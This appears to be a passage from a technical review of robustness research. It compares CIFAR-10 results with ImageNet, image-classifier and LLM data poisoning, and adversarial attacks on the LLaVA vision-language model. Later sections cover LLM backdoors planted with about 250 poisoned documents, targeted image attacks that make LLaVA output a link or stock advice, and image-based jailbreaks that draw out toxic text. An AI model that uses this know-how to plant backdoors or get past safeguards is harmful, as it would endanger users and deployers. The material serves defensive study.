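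They recommend it as a first screening step before attacks or formal proofs, but do not explain why edge-like gradients should go with robustness. The re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" is a reason for caution, because that network's gradients also looked meaningful to people, yet its robust accuracy was only 11% under a strong attack.

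## Natural changes in the data and poisoned training sets

Researchers also call a model robust if it stays accurate when its inputs change for reasons other than an attack, or if it behaves as intended after someone has tampered with its training data. Researchers have used CIFAR-10 to test both properties. Robustness to small perturbations does not guarantee either, so each needs its own comparison between CIFAR-10 and larger systems.

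### New test sets for old benchmarks

One of the mildest natural changes is a fresh set of photographs collected in the same way as the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built such a set as follows:

1. They traced the CIFAR-10 images back to their search keywords in 80 Million Tiny Images and listed the 25 most common keywords for each class. The most common one for airplanes was "stealth bomber".
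2. One researcher took the role of the original student labellers and picked about 9,000 unused images under the same keywords, following the original instructions.
3. A second researcher removed any that were unclear or broke the instructions.
4. The team drew about 2,000 images from the rest, giving each keyword the same share as in CIFAR-10, and replaced near-duplicates.

"Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?" (Recht et al., 2018) describes a new test set for CIFAR-10. The researchers ran no classifier on the images until the set was finished. Deep networks then scored about 4 to 10 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set.

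A year later the team did the same for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). To build a new set of 10,000 images, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in a similar period and paid crowd workers to check the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, where the team had added more models.

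The table shows three models from each dataset. The last column gives the difference between the two accuracies after applying Φ⁻¹ to each, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal cumulative distribution function used in the smoothing guarantee.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
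| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

The best CIFAR-10 network seems far less sensitive to the change than the other two when losses are measured in percentage points, but all three lost about the same amount in standard deviations. Recht and colleagues use a simple model to explain how this can happen. In it, every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty). If difficulties follow a bell curve and the new images are harder by a fixed amount on average, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same number of standard deviations. A classifier at 98% has few images near the limit of its skill,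 so it loses fewer percentage points from the same shift.

The order of the models hardly changed between the old and new test images of either dataset. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 on the new ImageNet images. This makes it unlikely that researchers had tuned their networks to the particular images in the old test sets, because the newest networks, which came after the most tuning, should then have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Chance can't explain the drops in accuracy either, because the margin of error was only about one point.

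The most likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder for the networks. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues recorded the share of crowd workers who picked each image as an example of its class. In the set used above, the average share was 73%, close to the original's 71%. When they chose images with an average share of 85%, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, and at 93% it rose by 2.1 points. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source. On CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old and new images that were hardest for the networks.

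So the ranking of models holds under this change of data but their scores don't, even when the task and the source of the images stay the same. The size of the drop didn't carry over from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet either, as the best CIFAR-10 model lost 3 points and the best ImageNet model lost 11.

Recht and colleagues also tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy on the new images was almost exactly what its accuracy on the original test set predicted, so adversarial training gave it no extra protection against this change in the data.

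### Artificial corruption and natural change

Collecting new photographs is slow, so many researchers test robustness by adding noise, blur or artificial fog to old ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined whether such tests predict how well a model performs under natural changes. It evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The natural conditions included the new ImageNet test set (ImageNetV2), everyday objects in varied scenes, and neighbouring frames from videos.

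More accurate models usually do better on any new test set, so raw accuracy there doesn't isolate robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β through the results of 78 ordinary models. It gives the accuracy to expect on the new test set from a model's accuracy on the old one. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that expectation:

ρ = (accuracy on the new test set) − β(accuracy on the old test set)

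EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, a network trained with 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. The curve predicts that an ordinary model at that level would drop 8.6 points, to 79.7%. The network still had most of that drop, falling 7.5 points to 80.8%, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

Robustness to artificial changes poorly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Excluding the ordinary models, the correlation was 0.24 for artificial corruptions and −0.05 for small adversarial perturbations. Robustness to corruptions correlated more strongly with effective robustness on two sets of single video frames (0.61 and 0.52), but no artificial test consistently predicted effective robustness across all the natural tests.

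A model can also have high effective robustness but low accuracy. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255 had an effective robustness of 0.5 points on ImageNetV2, against −0.8 for an ordinary ResNet-50. But its ImageNet accuracy was 62.4% instead of 76.1%, and in the linear fit by Recht and colleagues, a drop of that size corresponds to a drop of about 15 points on the new images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the difference in accuracy on the new test set between a model with a robustness method and the same model without it.

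Adversarial training did help with some natural changes. On one dataset, where a network had to label every frame in a run of similar video frames correctly, adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 points above the curve, although the ResNet-50s among them still scored 8.5 points below the ordinary ResNet-50. The clearest benefit was on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where one adversarially trained network scored 22.7 points above the curve and 5.7 points above its ordinary counterpart. Claims about the effect of adversarial training therefore need to specify the natural change.

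### When accuracies lie on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, make a more optimistic case for small benchmarks. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on changed images against its accuracy on ordinary test images, after converting both with Φ⁻¹. The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that a line accounts for.

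| Trained on | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another new test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with ImageNet pictures | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |

Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. This fits the results of Taori and colleagues better than it first appears to, because if nearly every model lies on the line, ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on the changed images very well, and little effective robustness is left for an artificial test to predict. Improving ordinary accuracy is then a dependable way to improve accuracy on the changed images, though it may not be the best way.

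Miller and colleagues offer a toy model of why lines appear. Two classes differ by a pattern μ with noise of standard deviation σ around it, and a classifier weighs the inputs by a list of weights θ. The change in the data multiplies the pattern by α and the noise by γ, and adds to the pattern a shift of length β in a direction Δ. Then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) · cos(θ, Δ)

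The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights θ and the shift. If the shift doesn't depend on the classifier, its direction is effectively random, and in d dimensions the cosine typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. That is 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image, so all classifiers stay close to the line. An attacker who knows θ can point the shift directly against it and make the cosine −1, which is about 55 times as large in magnitude. This is why ordinary accuracy can predict accuracy on new photographs well but robust accuracy hardly at all.

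The linear relationship also fails without an attacker. Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Each type of corruption also gave a closer linear fit on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which they do not explain. The failure was worse for models detecting tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from hospitals in the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

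In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to reverse the usual correlation, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse on new data. They also prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on new data under these conditions.

### Models pretrained on web data

Models pretrained on web data may have already seen examples of the change, so it may not be random with respect to their weights. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained on a billion Instagram images scored about 1.5 points above the ImageNetV2 curve. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million web images fell 0.2 points below it, so quantity alone isn't enough. On ImageNet-R, the largest gain from extra data was 29.1 points, but this is hard to interpret because a web collection may contain many paintings and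 drawings, which would make the test images less different from those networks' training data.

How people use the pretrained model matters too. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models on CIFAR-10 with no CIFAR-10 training, using only written descriptions of the classes, and both were slightly above the line. ImageNet networks that were also not trained on CIFAR-10, with their answers limited to its classes, were further above the line. Fine-tuning ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 made them more accurate on both test sets but moved them back onto the line.

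Fine-tuning didn't have this effect in every case. On photographs from wildlife cameras, fine-tuned ImageNet networks followed a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife data. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles helped with new camera positions, which a network can't learn from satellite images taken from directly above. If so, a CIFAR-10 test of pretraining could miss benefits that appear on more varied photographs. Results from two CLIP models on one small dataset are also weak evidence about web-trained models in general.

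### Poisoned training sets

In a poisoning attack, someone alters part of the training data so that the model misbehaves. A backdoor makes it misbehave whenever a trigger appears, such as a small patch in a picture or a certain phrase in a text. Other attacks need no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one particular image.

Much of the early evidence came from CIFAR-10. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that this evidence was fragile. They re-ran four published attacks in close to their original settings, where success rates were between 69% and 92%, and then changed one feature at a time. When training included random crops and flips, which are standard practice, the success rates of two attacks without triggers fell, from 92% to 51% for Feature Collision and from 88% to 19% for Convex Polytope. One backdoor attack dropped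 from 69% to 18% against a ResNet-18, a more realistic victim network than the one in the original study. Flipping the target image reduced Feature Collision's success rate to 7%.

The team then tested six attacks in the same way on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. "Fine-tuned" means the victim had already trained on clean data and the attacker knew the network.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | TinyImageNet, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
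|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 49% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 14% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 100% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26% | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 3% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 3% | 2.7% | 0% |

Against networks trained from scratch, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 2.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 44% of the time on TinyImageNet, where it used half as many poisoned images. That rise is far too large to be chance, but the two benchmarks also use different networks, so the dataset may not be the only cause. Bullseye Polytope's lead over Witches' Brew on TinyImageNet is uncertain, because each attack's figure there comes from 25 trials and has a standard error of nearly 10 points. In the fine-tuning tests, no attack succeeded more than 11% of the time on either dataset when the attacker didn't know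 the victim's network.

### Percentages and absolute numbers

Poisoning studies usually state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held this budget at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates still changed, with no consistent trend. Attacks measured at the same percentage on datasets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

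For language models, the percentage of poisoned data is misleading in a more predictable way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The amount of text grew with the model, at about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter. They tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Models of different sizes also acquired it at similar stages of training.

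The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model. Someone who had tested only that model might conclude that an attacker needs to poison 0.0035% of any training set. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 9.1 million tokens, or about 5,400 documents. The attack still needed only 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the tokens, so the estimate would be almost 22 times too high. Extrapolating from the 1% poisoning rate common on CIFAR-10 would give about 1.5 million documents and make the attack look impossible.

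The same mistake can undermine a defence. Suppose a filter guarantees that at most 0.001% of the tokens are poisoned. This would allow about 71 poisoned documents for the smallest model, fewer than the 100 that failed, but about 1,500 for the largest, six times as many as the attack needs.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution of the poison by additional clean text. In smaller experiments, they kept the model fixed and varied the poisoned share of the training data. Again, the number of poisoned examples the model saw mattered far more than their share. This held for a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German, and for one added in fine-tuning that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, by an amount that depended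 on how the poisoned examples had been spread through training.

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, claims only that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough for simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The number needed does not seem to be constant for image classifiers. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested attacks that poisoned a fixed 1% of the training set, so larger training sets contained more poisoned images. If only the number of poisoned images mattered, the attacks should have become steadily more successful as the dataset grew, but they didn't. A CIFAR-10 poisoning result therefore gives neither a percentage nor a count that can be applied to a language model.

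## Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and text, such as a question about the picture, and answers in text. The vision encoder, which processes the picture, is often the same kind of network as a large image classifier. Any results that carry over from image classifiers should therefore do so mainly through the encoder.

### From picture to text

Most of the experiments on these models use LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers a question about a photograph as follows:

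1. The vision encoder, which comes from CLIP, cuts a 336×336 picture into 576 patches of 14×14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers.
2. A small network called the projection converts each vector into a token of the kind that the language model uses for pieces of words.
3. The language model, Vicuna-7B, takes the 576 image tokens together with the tokens of the question and computes a probability for every possible next token.
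4. The model outputs one token, adds it to the input and repeats step 3 until the answer is complete.

CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images. LLaVA's developers froze CLIP's image encoder and trained only the projection and the language model, so an image that misleads CLIP also misleads LLaVA.

An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each pixel value affects the probability of each word. The input image has 338,688 values, 110 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. If each value can change by up to 8/255, the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to 18.3, compared with 1.74 on CIFAR-10.

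### Loss over a sentence

For a picture x, a prompt p and a correct answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L(x, p, y) = −Σₜ ln P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, p)

and the attacker looks for the perturbation that achieves

max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, p, y)

Suppose the correct caption is "A yellow train", with one token per word, and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The product is 0.36 and the loss is −ln 0.36, or 1.02. If a perturbation lowers the probability of "train" to 0.01, the loss rises to 5.40. On CIFAR-10 the answer is one of ten labels, so the loss depends on only one probability. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token answers.

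An attack can raise a vision-language model's loss without making its answer worse. It might change "train" to "locomotive" in a caption, which is still correct, whereas any change from the correct label on CIFAR-10 is an error. Researchers therefore score captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches several captions written by people. A CIDEr score can exceed 100. For visual question answering (VQA), they report accuracy.

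The attacker can also choose the exact text the model produces, by minimising the loss for that text instead of maximising the loss for the correct answer. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried this on LLaVA in *Robust CLIP*, using six target texts, including a link to a website and advice to sell one's stocks. They attacked 25 pictures per text, and all 150 attempts succeeded at a budget of only 2/255. The attack used 10,000 iterations per picture and was much less successful with 500, so a short test would have overstated the model's robustness.

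### Making the encoder robust

The usual defence is to train only the encoder against attacks and then put it back into the finished model. TeCoA, by Mao and colleagues, does this with ImageNet labels. CLIP's text encoder turns each class name into a vector, and CLIP assigns a picture to the class whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's own. TeCoA applies ordinary adversarial training to this classifier, so that an attacked picture of a cat stays closest to the text "a photo of a cat".

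Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with TeCoA's training. It uses only the 1,000 ImageNet classes and can distort how the encoder represents anything else. It also depends only on the direction of the picture's vector. If the original encoder gives a picture the vector (3, 4), TeCoA could change it to (6, 8) without affecting the classification, but LLaVA's projection also uses the length and would produce different tokens.

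Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It minimises

max_{‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one and z is an attacked copy of the picture x. The new encoder learns to give every attacked copy the vector that the original encoder gave the clean picture. LLaVA can then use the new encoder without retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that if a picture's new vector differs from the old one by, say, 5% of the old one's length, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1.

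FARE's training takes two passes through ImageNet with ten attack steps per image and uses about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Sim-CLIP, by Hossain and Imteaj, also fine-tunes the encoder without labels and keeps its output close to the original encoder's.

### Do CIFAR-10 scores predict caption scores?

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the same encoders on CIFAR-10 and inside LLaVA. The encoders classified CIFAR-10 images using only written class names, without fine-tuning on that dataset. The table gives results under attack at 4/255. COCO is a set of captioned photographs, and VQAv2 is a set of questions about pictures.

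| Encoder | Training budget | CIFAR-10 accuracy | COCO caption score | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 0.0% | 3.1 | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 31.0% | 30.3 | 21.8% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 25.9% | 31.0 | 23.0% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 37.1% | 35.3 | 31.7% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 34.6% | 40.9 | 30.5% |

Both defences, TeCoA and FARE, help on all three tests, and both work better with the larger training budget. These two effects carried over from CIFAR-10 to LLaVA, but the ranking of the two methods did not. At both training budgets, TeCoA does better than FARE on CIFAR-10 but worse on captions.

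The reversal at 4/255 puts FARE ahead only because its captions were better to begin with. On clean pictures, FARE's captions score 102.4 and TeCoA's 88.3, and both encoders keep 40% of their clean score under attack. A CIFAR-10 test with ten class names doesn't measure how much detail an encoder retains for writing captions.

CIFAR-10 is better at detecting large differences between encoders. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced ΔCLIP, an encoder trained adversarially from scratch on captioned web pictures. ΔCLIP scored 68.0% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, compared with 29.7% for TeCoA and 27.2% for FARE in the same test. When the encoders were used in LLaVA, its COCO captions scored 100.1 with ΔCLIP, 41.1 with TeCoA and 52.8 with FARE. However, ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the other two.

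Even this comparison favours CIFAR-10 more than most published results would, because it tests the encoder that the vision-language model will use. Leaderboard scores usually come from a WideResNet that will never be part of such a model.

### Eight encoders inside LLaVA

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared a wider range of encoders. They built a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B around each encoder and attacked it on 500 images from each of six datasets, two for captioning and four for question answering. They used the versions of FARE and Sim-CLIP fine-tuned at 4/255 and retrained them at 336 pixels to match CLIP's image size.

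The team used two attacks. The single attack runs APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack, for 100 iterations against one correct answer. The ensemble attack repeats APGD against several correct answers, then attacks the surviving pictures again with more precise arithmetic. The table gives average caption scores on COCO and Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | Clean | Single attack, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
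|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | None | 100.34 | 5.06 | 1.09 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels only | 54.33 | 20.32 | 7.26 |
| Sim-CLIP ViT-L | Short fine-tuning of CLIP | 85.63 | 30.26 | 11.18 |
| FARE ViT-L | Short fine-tuning of CLIP | 87.56 | 38.98 | 13.03 |
| AdvXL ViT-H | Web captions, then ImageNet labels | 82.89 | 54.72 | 32.93 |
| AdvXL ViT-G | Web captions, then ImageNet labels | 85.71 | 56.25 | 34.39 |
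| AdvXL ViT-L | Web captions only | 96.10 | 64.10 | 41.57 |
| AdvXL ViT-H | Web captions only | 100.01 | 69.62 | 44.25 |

The comparison between FARE and the caption-trained ViT-L is the most useful because both have the same architecture and about 300 million parameters. The caption-trained encoder, which had long adversarial pretraining on captioned web pictures, produced better captions than FARE on clean pictures and had more than three times FARE's captioning score under the ensemble attack. Its average accuracy on the four sets of questions under that attack was 25.92%, compared with 14.19% for FARE. The exception was VizWiz, a set of questions from visually impaired people, where the two were about level, with FARE at 23.91% and the caption-trained encoder at 23.04%.

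### Image-only training or small scale?

The ViT-B's low scores don't establish Malik and colleagues' conclusion that robustness learned from images alone doesn't transfer to multimodal tasks. The ViT-B has about 86 million parameters, less than a third as many as the ViT-L, and was trained on about 1.3 million images, compared with more than a billion for the ViT-L. Either difference could lower its scores even if captions had no effect.

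The ViT-B's clean score is 54.33, far below that of every other encoder, so it gives the language model much less useful information even without an attack. Under the ensemble attack it keeps 13% of that score, about the same share as Sim-CLIP (13%) and FARE (15%), while the caption-trained ViT-L keeps 43%. The ViT-B's robustness therefore carried over about as well as that of the two fine-tuned CLIP encoders, and much of its disadvantage came from captions that were already poor before the attack.

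The two versions of ViT-H give better evidence that the type of training matters. They are the same size and had the same kind of pretraining on web captions, but one was then adversarially trained further on ImageNet labels. That version scored 32.93 under the ensemble attack, compared with 44.25 for the other, although it had trained on more images. The largest difference was on TextVQA, which asks questions about text in images, where clean accuracy was 20.96% with the ImageNet stage and 42.26% without it. A network can learn the ImageNet classes without learning to read, and the extra training seems to have damaged the model's ability to read.

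This still doesn't isolate the effect of captions, because the ImageNet stage also narrowed the range of pictures. A direct test would train two ViT-L encoders on the same billion web pictures, with the same attacks and number of training samples. One would learn to match pictures with captions, and the other would learn from the pictures alone, for example by giving two altered copies of a picture similar vectors. If LLaVA were much more robust with the caption-trained encoder than with the other, the captions would be responsible. If its robustness were about equal with both, the scale of training would be the better explanation.

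An experiment that needs less compute could test the effect of network size alone. Malik and colleagues had access to a ConvNeXt-L that was adversarially trained only on ImageNet and, at about 200 million parameters, is much closer in size to the ViT-L. They included it in a preliminary test but did not report LLaVA results for it.

### How attack strength changes the verdict

At the same perturbation budget, FARE's average caption score is 38.98 under the single attack and 13.03 under the stronger ensemble, a fall of two thirds. The caption-trained ViT-L's score falls by only a third, so it is 1.6 times FARE's score under the single attack and 3.2 times under the ensemble.

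On question answering, FARE and the ImageNet-tuned AdvXL ViT-H are effectively tied under the single attack at 8/255, averaging 25.92% and 25.76%. Under the stronger ensemble attack, the AdvXL encoder leads by 21.28% to 14.19%.

An attack against a single correct caption has a weakness that doesn't arise on CIFAR-10. People may caption the same photograph "a yellow train on the tracks" or "a locomotive at a station", and an attack against one caption can push the model towards the other. Attacking several correct answers makes this less likely. Arithmetic precision also matters, because very small gradients can round to zero in the 16-bit arithmetic used to save time in the first stage.

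Even the ensemble attack uses only one kind of gradient search, and it runs far fewer iterations than the 1,900 that AutoAttack runs on a robust CIFAR-10 image. A better attack could still lower the scores of the leading encoders.

How much a simple defence helps depends on the attack. Earlier work had reported that changing the prompt, for instance by warning the model that the picture may be altered, makes an ordinary LLaVA more robust. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) repeated this test with the ensemble attack at 4/255, and the best prompt raised the COCO caption score only from 2.98 to 5.32.

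The second defence adds random noise to the picture before it reaches the encoder. It raised an ordinary LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, even when Malik and colleagues averaged the attack over many noisy copies. The noise moves the encoder's output for an attacked picture back towards its output for the clean one, raising the cosine similarity between them from 0.53 to 0.71. But Malik and colleagues caution that the benefit does not extend to an attacker who adapts fully to the defence. Random defences on CIFAR-10 have often looked strong until someone designed an attack adapted to them, so this defence needs to be tested against adaptive attacks too.

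### Adversarial training of the whole model

Developers could apply adversarial training to the whole vision-language model instead of making only the encoder robust. The attack would then raise the loss over the answer, and the model would learn to answer correctly despite the attack. Malik and colleagues tried this in the second stage of LLaVA's training, when the model learns to follow instructions. They used a budget of 4/255 and three attack steps, and updated the projection and the language model but not the encoder.

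With the standard CLIP encoder, the result was worse than no defence. The average caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, while scores under the ensemble attack stayed close to zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues report the same failure and call the result a "completely crashed model".

Malik and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's fragile features. The attack may change the encoder's output so much that the image tokens become useless during training, and the language model learns to answer from the text alone. The drop on clean pictures would fit this explanation. Replacing the pictures with blank ones would test it, because a model that ignores pictures should perform almost as well without them.

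This result would have been hard to predict from results on image classifiers. On ImageNet, adversarial training worked better when it started from a network trained only on clean photographs. Those experiments trained the whole network over many passes through the data, whereas Malik and colleagues kept the fragile encoder fixed.

The same procedure improved robustness when the encoder was the caption-trained ViT-L. Under the ensemble attack at 8/255, the average caption score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, the caption score fell by 4.0 points and accuracy on questions fell by 2.4 percentage points.

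The two teams disagree about whether to update the encoder at this stage. Malik and colleagues found that updating it lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang, Xie and colleagues updated theirs at a twentieth of the usual learning rate while training on attacks of up to 8/255, and accuracy on VQAv2 under attacks of that size rose from 41.1% to 52.4%. The slower updates may have preserved the encoder's robustness, but the teams also used different encoders and training attacks, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

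### The alignment test as a cheap proxy

Building a LLaVA around every candidate encoder takes a lot of computation. Malik and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs only one new layer:

1. Pass ImageNet pictures through both the robust encoder and the original CLIP encoder.
2. Train a single linear layer to convert the robust encoder's vector for each picture into CLIP's vector for the same picture. Both encoders stay fixed.
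3. Use the converted vectors to classify pictures from several datasets by comparing them with CLIP's vectors for the class names.
4. Attack the pictures with ten steps of PGD at 1/255 and measure the remaining accuracy.

An encoder can do well on this test only if its features survive the attack and contain the information that CLIP uses to connect pictures with words. *Robust-LLaVA* ran the test on datasets including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a set of pet photographs. The two AdvXL encoders scored between 40% and 85% across these datasets, while the smaller encoders trained only on ImageNet stayed below 60% on every one. As the test had predicted, the AdvXL encoders later did much better than the smaller ones inside LLaVA too.

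This test is a more sensible proxy for choosing an encoder than a CIFAR-10 leaderboard score, because it evaluates the network the developer intends to use. It also checks for a connection to language, which an ordinary classification score doesn't measure. Some of the images can still come from CIFAR-10.

The evidence that it works is still limited. Malik and colleagues report LLaVA results for only three of the robust encoders in the published comparison: the two AdvXL networks and the ViT-B. These differ so much in size and training data that almost any measure would have ranked them correctly, including ImageNet robust accuracy or parameter count. The attack is also very weak. Its budget of 1/255 is an eighth of the largest used on LLaVA, where the comparison of encoders changed even between two stronger attacks.

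TeCoA and FARE would make a harder test. Both started from CLIP, so the linear layer would have little to convert, and the alignment test would be close to the classification test that Schlarmann and colleagues ran. On CIFAR-10, that classification test ranked the two methods in the opposite order from captioning. The average over 13 datasets at 4/255 ranked the encoders trained at 4/255 correctly, but by only half a point, and still ranked those trained at 2/255 incorrectly, by 6.5 points.

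To show that the alignment test can replace CIFAR-10 as a proxy, researchers would need to use it to rank about a dozen encoders of similar size before building a LLaVA model around each one. They could then check whether the test predicts the LLaVA models' final scores better than CIFAR-10 or ImageNet accuracy does.

### Combined encoders, fog and jailbreaks

Some vision-language models use two encoders to capture more detail. *Robust-LLaVA* tested whether a robust encoder can protect a non-robust one. With AdvXL's ViT-G alone, LLaVA's COCO captions scored 93.21 under a single attack at 4/255. Adding the standard CLIP encoder raised the score on clean images from 110.40 to 125.94 but lowered the score under attack to 18.07, close to the 12.35 of CLIP alone. Pairing the ViT-G with FARE gave a score of 64.76 under attack, slightly above the 61.07 of FARE alone.

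On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing also combine a robust network with an ordinary one, yet they are among the most robust entries on the leaderboard. Such a combination can therefore be robust, but LLaVA's ordinary training does nothing to make the language model rely more on the robust encoder's tokens than on CLIP's.

Robust encoders can also make a model more sensitive to natural changes. As artificial fog went from the mildest to the strongest setting, the caption score fell by 14% with CLIP, 57% with AdvXL's ViT-G and 84% with FARE. But with JPEG compression, the score fell most with CLIP, by 11%, compared with 8% with FARE and 2% with the ViT-G. This matches the results from ImageNet classifiers, where adversarial training helped with some changes in the data and not with others.

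An altered picture can also serve as a jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. *Robust-LLaVA* paired pictures altered by up to 128/255, half the pixel range, with 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text. LLaVA gave 503 toxic answers with CLIP as its image encoder, 299 with FARE, 272 with AdvXL's ViT-H and 137 with AdvXL's ViT-G. The two AdvXL encoders have nearly equal caption scores under attack, but ViT-H allowed about twice as many toxic answers as ViT-G. Caption robustness is therefore a poor guide to exactly how well a model resists jailbreaks.

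A different kind of jailbreak places harmful words and images in the picture itself, so no perturbation budget applies. It succeeded 62% of the time with CLIP, 56% with FARE and 45% to 48% with the AdvXL encoders. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that their own jailbreak tests, which also favoured robust encoders, may overestimate robustness because jailbreak attacks are still improving.

### Commercial models

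Companies that sell access to a multimodal model usually keep its weights secret, so an attacker can't compute the gradients that these attacks need. In a transfer attack, the attacker can instead use an open model to prepare an image and then submit it to the commercial model.

Schlarmann and colleagues measured how well adversarial images transfer between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which have different language models but the same CLIP encoder. Images prepared on OpenFlamingo at 4/255 reduced LLaVA's COCO caption score from 115.5 to 25.5. When LLaVA used the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it scored 108.8 on the same images, above its average of 102.4 on clean images from the full dataset. The shared encoder probably explains much of the attack's success against the ordinary LLaVA, so a commercial model with an unknown encoder should be harder to attack with small perturbations.

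Attacks on commercial models have nevertheless succeeded. Schlarmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Dong and colleagues fooled Google's chatbot Bard with altered images. The perturbations were large, so the result doesn't show how Bard would have performed against changes limited to 4/255, and it is weak evidence about the models that have since replaced Bard.

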